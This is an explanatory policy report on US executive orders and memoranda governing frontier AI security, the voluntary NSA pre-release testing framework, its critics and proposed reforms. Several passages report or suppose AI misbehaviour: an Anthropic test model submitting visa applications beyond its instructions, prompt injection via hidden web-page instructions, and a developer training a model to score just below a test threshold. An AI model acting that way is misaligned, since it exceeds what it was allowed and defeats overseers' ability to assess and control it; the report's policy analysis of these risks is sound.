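# Executive-Branch Powers over AI Security and Reliability in the United States

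## What federal executive action is and what it has ordered on AI so far

The executive branch of the United States government consists of the president and the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Congress writes the statutes and approves the spending, and the president directs the agencies in using the powers those statutes grant. Executive action usually means what the executive branch does without a new act of Congress. Since 2023, two presidents have used it to deal with advanced AI, especially frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. A small number of private companies develop these models.

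In June 2026, Donald Trump signed his two main directives on the security of these models: Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409) on 2 June, and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which concerns the military, the intelligence services and other national security agencies, on 5 June. Neither places a duty on developers that do not sell to the government. This is partly because of policy and partly because of the legal instruments, which differ considerably in whom they can bind.

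### The instruments and whom they bind

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to federal officials. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and cites the authority the president relies on, according to *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Ballotpedia's page on a 2025 order about AI. A presidential memorandum binds officials in the same way but has fewer formalities. For example, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to fifteen officials, from the Secretary of State to the National Cyber Director, and section 3(d) provides for a classified annex.

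The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), one level down, is the White House office that prepares the president's budget and supervises how agencies run. It issues memoranda that agencies have to follow. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI outside national security systems. Such a memorandum affects companies only indirectly, when they sell to agencies that must follow it.

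A binding operational directive is a compulsory instruction about network security that the Secretary of Homeland Security issues through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. It binds only civilian federal agencies. In section 2(c) of EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told CISA to use such directives "and other guidance" for several purposes. One was to speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems, which CISA can order. Another was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, but CISA can't compel them to accept that help.

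The executive branch can bind private companies through agency rules and contract clauses. An agency rule has the force of law for everyone it covers if Congress gave the agency power over the matter. The agency must usually publish a draft and consider comments before the rule takes effect, so a rule takes longer than an order to make or undo. Neither of the June 2026 directives calls for a new rule on AI developers.

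The government can bind AI companies through the contracts they sign, but these requirements don't apply to a developer with no federal customers. In section 2(c) of NSPM-11, Trump directed the national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no vendor can switch off, degrade or materially alter an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under section 3(b), agency heads must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year.

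Officials must act on a president's order at once because they work for him. Trump needed no new law to give the Secretary of War thirty days to prioritise the cyber defence of the department's own systems. The president can compel an AI developer's managers, who do not work for him, only with a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives him. Courts also have doctrines about how broadly an old statute can be applied.

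In 2023, Joe Biden relied on such a statute, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial production for national defence. He invoked it in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models.

Trump took no comparable step in EO 14409. Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework through which developers "would be able to" show the government a model before release, so that the National Security Agency (NSA) can judge the model's hacking ability. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This clause limits what officials can read into section 3, but it would not stop Trump from signing a different order under a different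 statute.

Section 4 is the only part of EO 14409 backed by penalties against private persons. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing laws that Congress passed long ago, including the computer fraud and wire fraud statutes, against criminals who use AI to break into computers. The section adds no offence, so prosecutors could have brought the same cases before the order.

Funding also limits what these directives can do. Both June directives include the standard condition that officials shall implement them "subject to the availability of appropriations". Under the Constitution, no agency may spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the president cannot appropriate any himself. An agency that receives a new task must therefore pay for it from funds it already holds for that kind of purpose, or delay the task if it has none. For example, Trump wanted to support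 applicants who develop AI tools for finding software flaws, but in section 2(e) of EO 14409 he could only order OMB to determine within thirty days whether any existing grant programme had relevant money left.

Both directives also end by stating that they create no right enforceable against the government. If an agency misses a deadline in EO 14409, a hospital relying on the result cannot sue under the order. The president can still press the agency, and congressional committees can question it.

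### What the government means by security and reliability

EO 14409 has "security" in its title but does not define it. Section 6 of NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems from design through deployment, across the whole "AI technology stack". The stack runs from chips and data centres to the models and the applications built on them. The three properties come from ordinary computer security. An AI model loses confidentiality when an outsider copies it, integrity when someone tampers with it or its training data, and availability when the people who depend on it cannot use it.

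Reliability is a different property, defined as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Section 6 lists three related properties alongside it. Robustness means maintaining a level of performance when circumstances vary, including outside the conditions the system was meant for. Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's actions and their results, and to correct the system where necessary.

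Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a developer's servers and copies a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. This is a severe security failure, because the thief can now run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. But the model may still work as reliably for the thief as it did for paying customers, and no test of its behaviour would have revealed the theft.

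In October 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the first case before a new White House task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The report appeared under a headline about "rogue behaviour". A model can act this way even when nobody has stolen or tampered with its weights. If its instructions did not cover sending forms to a government office, it did not perform as required, which is a reliability failure. Whether controllability also failed depends on whether the staff in charge could see the applications going out and stop them.

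Security and reliability overlap. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can make an otherwise reliable model misbehave, so a security breach can appear as a reliability failure. NSPM-11's definition of "AI incident response" covers both technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks, evidently to include such cases. Security and reliability still need different remedies. Better locks and staff vetting protect a model's weights, and behavioural tests can show whether it oversteps its task, but neither measure addresses both problems.

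On this reading, EO 14409 is almost entirely about security. It never uses the word "reliability", and hacking is the only ability section 3 sets up an assessment for. NSPM-11 covers reliability, but mainly that of the systems national security agencies buy and use. Both documents largely leave out commercial models that misbehave inside their developer's own laboratory, as in the Anthropic case.

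### From EO 14110 to the June 2026 directives

Biden signed EO 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered a wide range of issues, including the safety of AI systems, privacy, discrimination and lost jobs, according to the short summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The revocation also ended the instruction to require reports from developers. Congress did not have to vote, because a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order alone.

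Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, in which he called for an action plan on AI and a review of what agencies had done under the revoked order (US Code notes, reproduced by CounselStack). The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It had less legal force than an order because it was a statement of policy with recommendations to agencies. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which concerns state AI laws. The White House fact sheet for EO 14409, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents these steps and a March 2026 national cyber strategy as a single progression leading up to the June order.

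The tone of the preamble to EO 14409 is still that of 2025, with its complaint about "overly burdensome regulation", but Trump also acknowledged there that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". NSPM-11, three days afterwards, replaced National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's 2024 directive on the same agencies, which had outlived EO 14110 by well over a year. Between them the two texts set many tasks with short deadlines. Counting from the dates of signature gives this calendar for the main ones:

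| Due in 2026 | Directive | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | EO 14409 | Put first the cyber defence of national security systems and of the Department of War's systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Secretary of War |
| 2 July | EO 14409 | Issue directives and guidance to defend civilian agencies and widen access to security tools | CISA |
| 2 July | EO 14409 | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate patches | Treasury, with the NSA and CISA |
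| 2 July | EO 14409 | Look for existing grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | OMB |
| 1 August | EO 14409 | Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management |
| 1 August | EO 14409 | Set up the classified test of hacking ability and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| 3 September | NSPM-11 | Revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | Secretary of War |
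| 3 September | NSPM-11 | Issue a policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems; OMB |
| 3 September | NSPM-11 | Plan the computing that national security agencies need, including an AI test range | President's science adviser; OMB |
| 3 October | NSPM-11 | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI from theft and copying | Secretaries of War and Energy, intelligence director, NSA |
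| 3 October | NSPM-11 | Write baseline AI security practices and standard testing methods for national security agencies | Secretary of War, intelligence director, NSA |

Observers disagreed about whether the new memorandum loosened or tightened restraints on AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed its references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* presented the June directives as a partial turn towards restraint, citing their passages on testing and on dependence on contractors.

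Each can cite part of the text. Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", and section 2(a) requires the newest models "without delay". The memorandum's public text is only an outline, and how rigorous the testing must be depends on the methods due on 3 October. Those methods went first to the White House for review, with publication only "where appropriate".

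### The renaming order and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and has no penalty.

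For now, "super intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in federal law. *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, an article by lawyers at Wiley on Mondaq, gives that meaning as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition is broad enough to include a spam filter.

The order still illustrates what a presidential order can and cannot do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, soon posted a notice that it was changing its vocabulary. Private companies may still say "AI", although Trump wrote on social media on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who does so as "THE ENEMY". Arnold & Porter point out that he named no penalty, and a social media post does not have the force of an order.

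The only part that could have legal effect is a request for draft legislation. The president's science adviser had sixty days, until late November, to send him a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could enact the new definition. If it did, a broader or narrower definition would change which products fall under every law that uses the term.

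On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Within a week, on Sunday, 4 October, he announced a task force to follow up on the accord, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. According to the Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former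 AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The window should therefore close around 12 February 2027, with a report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The reported charter covers subjects including AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. It also covers whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

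The members divided the work at that first meeting. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took responsibility for carrying out the Accord. CNA, in *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, lists three other committees: Michael's on reporting and response, Kupor's on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee is to work out how laboratories can warn the government early when something goes wrong.

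The Force also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other areas with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic includes the reliability questions that EO 14409 left out, but so far they are only being studied. According to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, new laws or rules did not come up at the meeting.

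All the same, the leaders of the Force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force is a coordinating and advisory body, and its charter gives it no power to fine anyone. Its leaders' threats rely on the powers of their other offices. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department, which both have statutes to enforce, would deal with wrongdoing. The Justice Department has since set up a separate task force to coordinate its AI cases and handle dealings with Clayton's group. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the internal memorandum that created it, which was dated 13 October and announced by the department on 5 November.

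Democrats in Congress thought this was inadequate. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity.

Kupor had argued the other side in a television interview on 12 October, which MeriTalk covers in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said existing product-liability and corporate-responsibility law already gives the government leverage over developers. He wanted officials to be able to check companies' safety claims themselves, and he warned that a slowdown in America would not slow its adversaries. Trahan's point about durability is hard to answer now that EO 14110 has been revoked. Kupor's case is stronger for harms that have already happened than for those officials hope to prevent, because liability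 law mostly applies after an injury.

On 3 December, the Force got the companies to agree to some dates. According to the White House's account, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six signatories agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for reviews by independent board committees by 31 January 2027. These promises include no legal means for the government to enforce them.

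### Four kinds of gap

"The government has not dealt with this" can describe four quite different situations, and the cure depends on which one it is.

A measure is unordered when nobody has told an agency to take it. The clearest example is mandatory incident reporting. Neither EO 14409 nor NSPM-11 directs any agency to make developers report stolen or misbehaving models, and the Force is still considering whether the law should require such reports. Trump could order an agency to start work on a reporting requirement now, but the agency would need authority from a statute to make it binding on companies.

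A measure is voluntary when an agency is ordered to act but developers may decline to take part. Early access to models under section 3(b) of EO 14409 is voluntary in this sense. It can work well as long as companies see an advantage in it. However, a developer that declines breaks no law, and its model may be the one officials most want to see.

An undelivered measure is one that has been ordered but whose product is missing or secret. The classified annex to NSPM-11, for example, was due by 3 September 2026, but people without a security clearance cannot inspect it, so they cannot easily tell whether it is finished. A president or congressional committee willing to ask for the document would need no new authority to do so.

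A task is unfunded when it has no money or staff. In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, Trump asked for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, "subject to the availability of appropriations", but the memorandum provides no money to build one. Even if officials complete the plan on time, they cannot build the range until they find money that Congress has already appropriated for such a purpose or Congress appropriates more.

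## Government testing of new models for hacking ability

Two of these gaps affect the model testing that Trump ordered in section 3 of EO 14409. Developers may decline to take part, and the government has not published the rules of the process.

The order came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A model that finds flaws helps whichever side gets it first, defenders or attackers. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could strengthen their defences before others had the technology, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Section 3 adds the federal government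 as a recipient, ahead of the selected organisations.

### The steps in section 3

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, a set of secret tests to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order neither quantifies nor describes this threshold. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the framework would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to each new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

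The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Read literally, though, the White House text of the order has the NSA director decide where the threshold lies, while section 3(b) leaves it to "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model meets it. Most commentators think the NSA director makes both decisions, and the order names nobody else for the second.

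Suppose a developer has a new model that writes working attacks on common software. The developer plans to give the model to a few banks and software companies on 1 March 2027 and to sell it to the public on 1 April.

The developer can first choose whether to approach the government. If it does not, it breaks no law and can keep to its schedule. The NSA could presumably run its benchmark on the model after 1 April, like any other customer, but by then defenders would have lost the chance of a head start.

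If the developer comes forward, officials test the model against the threshold and share their assessment "as appropriate". The company might therefore learn the result but little about how the testers reached it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) suggests that developers without security clearances may not learn even the result.

If the model passes the threshold, the developer can decline a second time by refusing further access. If the developer agrees, officials may use the model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive it, so from 30 January at the earliest. The framework must protect the company's trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders. The order does not require a developer to wait until the testers have finished, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*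 (2026) points out.

Developers and officials are then supposed to choose the trusted partners together. The order has no rule for settling disagreements, such as when officials want to include a rural hospital network and the company prefers a large customer. Because the framework is voluntary, the developer can also decline to choose jointly and pick its own partners.

On 1 April the developer can release the model to everyone, whatever the testers found. Officials may warn the company or ask it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release, and section 3(c) bars interpreting it as requiring a licence or permit. They would need another law to hold a model back, such as the export controls that the administration used against two Anthropic models in June.

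TechTarget describes the framework as "voluntary on paper" and suggests that businesses with government contracts may come to treat participation as an unofficial requirement.

### The dispute over 90 days

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May. The White House postponed the ceremony after pressure from people in the technology industry, according to an Axios report cited in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*. Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, both in section 3 (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three lead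 agencies must consult.

Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer". He argued that laboratories already spend some weeks on checks before a release, so a 30-day review can run alongside those checks, while a 90-day review would delay the product. He added that White House lawyers had told him these were calendar days, not business days.

In May, Steve Bannon and more than fifty other conservative supporters of Trump signed a letter from the group Humans First asking for compulsory testing and government approval of dangerous models before deployment. They worried about systems that could help someone design a biological weapon, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. SAN's *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* notes that officials who supported testing had not supported approval. According to Tom's Hardware, an early, unsigned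 draft would have made the review mandatory.

The order's time limit applies only to federal testing. A bank or utility can repair its systems afterwards, between the release to partners and the release to the public, but the order sets no minimum length for that period. In the example above, the developer chose 31 days. A 90-day testing window would have let the NSA test the model more thoroughly, but it would have given the bank more time only if officials had shared their findings before the partners got access.

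### What has happened since August

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said, and the White House briefed companies on it on 4 August. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified, but that the White House did not publish it. Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said on the day of the briefing that these three and Meta had yet to see the details. Semafor also reported that observers expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

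Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask for an unclassified explanation of how it limits access to advanced models. They argued that a "black-box" process would push customers towards Chinese models because buyers could not predict when an American model might be withdrawn. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they also noted that OpenAI had limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials.

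On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also called for the framework's public release. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), accepted that the government might have good reason to withhold some portions, but asked to see the framework's standards, requirements and structure. It also objected that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench them. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers had generally been absent from the administration's conversations.

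Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued a few days earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It wants the framework and the administration's account of its legal authority. If the framework is indeed unclassified, the government can't rely on the law's exemption for classified records, though it may claim others. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the framework was still unreleased on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked officials about the industry's influence on it.

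Neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public therefore knows about particular tests only what the participants choose to mention. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". His remark is evidence that at least one leading company takes part, but it does not show whether the NSA found Astra to be a covered frontier model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

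American officials have also tried to control who sees a model before they do. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, and said that only a set of American organisations had access. Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

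A senior American official explained that the White House wanted to review the models, and secure American systems, before any partner received them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which the British institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Both statements can be true if the Americans had tested Astra first.

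The request fits the order in section 3, which puts the government before "other trusted partners". But the section does not require a company to withhold a model from an ally, so the White House could only ask the company to do so.

Within weeks, on 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* described this as a reversal of American policy. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, Narayan said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

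Sean Cairncross, who implemented the June order as National Cyber Director, lost his post in November. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* names Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his successor and adds that Cairncross had clashed with colleagues and industry figures over how to increase oversight without burdensome regulation. Davies could recommend publishing or tightening the framework she inherits, and neither would require changing the order.

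### One agency as rule-maker and judge

In October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a detailed criticism of section 3. The NSA director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside has the standing or the expertise to catch a mistake. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls this a "concentration of authority with no outside validation".

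The order contains some checks, but the officials involved all work for the president. The Treasury and CISA share the task of building the benchmark, and the director must consult several officials before deciding, though consultation does not give them a veto. Hickok adds that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and requires no unclassified summary for legislators.

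An outside assessor would be most useful for catching cases where the NSA wrongly clears a dangerous model. Such a model may go on sale without any bank or utility having had a head start, and outsiders have no test results from which to spot the error. If the NSA instead wrongly finds that a harmless model passes the threshold, the developer loses some time in a process it is free to leave. The British institute can provide a partial check when it has access, but CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, no longer publishes its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

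The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order directs agencies to assess how models might serve both defensive and offensive operations. An agency that learns of a flaw through a borrowed model could want to have the flaw repaired or to exploit it. Section 3(b) calls for "use" restrictions on the models that developers lend, which might settle whether agencies may exploit the flaws they find, but any such restrictions are in the unpublished framework.

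Another worry is that officials could abuse their discretion. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology saw "a lot of sense" in letting infrastructure operators patch flaws early, but he told Engadget he feared an administration could use security as a pretext to handicap a model it disliked politically. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the government. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

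A developer that fears such treatment can stay out of section 3, but a hospital cannot protect itself that way if officials leave it off the partner list. Without published criteria, the hospital also cannot tell whether officials excluded it because it was unqualified or because they disfavoured it.

### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon designate some of its federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are private organisations, often run by universities or nonprofits, that work for a sponsoring agency over many years. The four proposed candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal officials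 would still make the final decision. The arrangement would follow FedRAMP, the programme in which independent assessors examine a cloud service's security before federal agencies approve its use.

Under the second change, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions an organisation performs. The criteria might include whether the organisation runs a service that many people depend on, can repair flaws quickly and can protect a borrowed model from theft.

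The centres have secure facilities, technical staff and existing contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. They are much less independent of the NSA, which belongs to the department that funds them. They would be well placed to catch a technical error in the benchmark, but would struggle to resist pressure from the Pentagon's leadership. An assessor sponsored by another department would be a stronger check, though it might need time to get the clearances.

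If the benchmark's contents were public, foreign intelligence services could work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok concedes. A developer could also train a model to score just below a published threshold. These are good reasons to keep the test questions and perhaps the threshold secret, but weaker reasons to hide the partner criteria or the steps a company must follow. The Americans for Responsible Innovation coalition asked for little more than those criteria and steps.

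The other concern is speed, since an extra assessor needs time. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges the delay but calls it manageable. Sacks's argument about release dates would not apply if the centre worked alongside the NSA within the same 30 days, but developers would have a new reason to decline testing if the centre began only after the NSA had finished.

Representative Josh Gottheimer says that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill for compulsory reviews, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would divide the two roles differently, with the Commerce Department writing the rules and the NSA examining the models. His concern about clearances applies less to defence research centres, which routinely do secret work, but it is unclear whether they have enough staff to test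 every major release.

### What an amending order would contain

Trump could make these changes by signing an order that amends section 3. The order would direct the Secretary of War to name the assessing centres and require a written assessment before the NSA director decides, within the existing 30 days. It would also set a deadline for NIST to publish the partner criteria. To answer the coalition and Hickok, it could order the release of the unclassified framework and an annual report to Congress on how many models were tested and how many were found to be covered. The president could also have the framework released without an order, by telling his staff to publish it.

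The Pentagon can assign the assessments under its contracts with the centres, provided the work fits each centre's agreed purpose and existing funds cover it. Congress has often capped how much staff time the department may buy from such centres in a year. NIST could issue the partner criteria as voluntary standards or guidelines, which it already has statutory authority to write.

The government needs the developer's consent to access its models, and a cooperative research and development agreement is a suitable way to record that consent. Under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, as Congress amended it in 1986, a federal laboratory may sign such an agreement with a company and contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not money. The law protects trade secrets the company shares. It also lets the laboratory withhold results for up to five years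 if they would have been trade secrets had they come from the company. The parties could add a clause barring the NSA from using a borrowed model, or the flaws it finds, for offensive operations.

Such an agreement could also cover a developer's future models, so that the company decided once whether to take part, rather than before each release. It would then be contractually required to give the government access for as long as the agreement lasted. A developer that refused to sign would have no such obligation, and section 3(c) would not need to change.

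## Testing for biological risk and for models that act against instructions

Under the present order, even a developer that signed such an agreement would offer its models for only one kind of test, because section 3(a) of EO 14409, as published in the Federal Register, mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that is mediocre at breaking into computers but can help a beginner grow a virus would stay below the threshold, so the 30 days of government access would never begin. The same would be true of a model that often exceeds its instructions but is no better than its predecessors at finding software flaws.

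The agencies may have gone further in their unpublished framework, but outsiders don't know which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a longer shift in federal policy, away from making AI systems respect human values and towards protecting the systems from attack.

### Government tests for biological risk

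In his 2024 memorandum on national security and AI, Biden told the Commerce Department's testing centre, now CAISI, to test frontier models, if their developers agreed, for risks in biology, chemistry and autonomous behaviour as well as cybersecurity. Trump replaced that memorandum with NSPM-11. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the current White House guidance as focused on cyber threats.

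Some of the testing seems to have continued after the instruction ended. In May 2026, CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The laboratories also supply versions with weaker safeguards, which is important for biological testing because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to discuss a pathogen. The total does not separate biology evaluations from hacking evaluations, so it is unclear how much biological testing the government still does.

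The private testers have little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit and then got four, according to its statement, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

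Recent evidence and warnings about biological risk give reasons to want better tests. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that he expected a "Mythos moment" for biology within a year.

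The best evidence against alarm is a randomised laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus from its genetic material. Some had help from the AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, against about 7% of the internet group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was significant either.

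Only nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. With so few, the researchers could have detected a very large effect but not a moderate one. Their pooled estimate was 1.4 times the chance of success on a typical task for novices with AI help, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI help lowers the chance) to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists. It can't show the same for the models of December 2026, which handle much longer technical work, and it did not test how much a model helps people who already have laboratory training.

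It also suggests that a government tester should not rely on written benchmarks alone, since models that outscored virologists on written tests helped beginners so little in the laboratory. But the laboratory work took a summer and the results came out the following February, so a trial of this kind can't fit into a 30-day review. CAISI could run one every year or so on the current models to check whether its quicker tests predict laboratory results.

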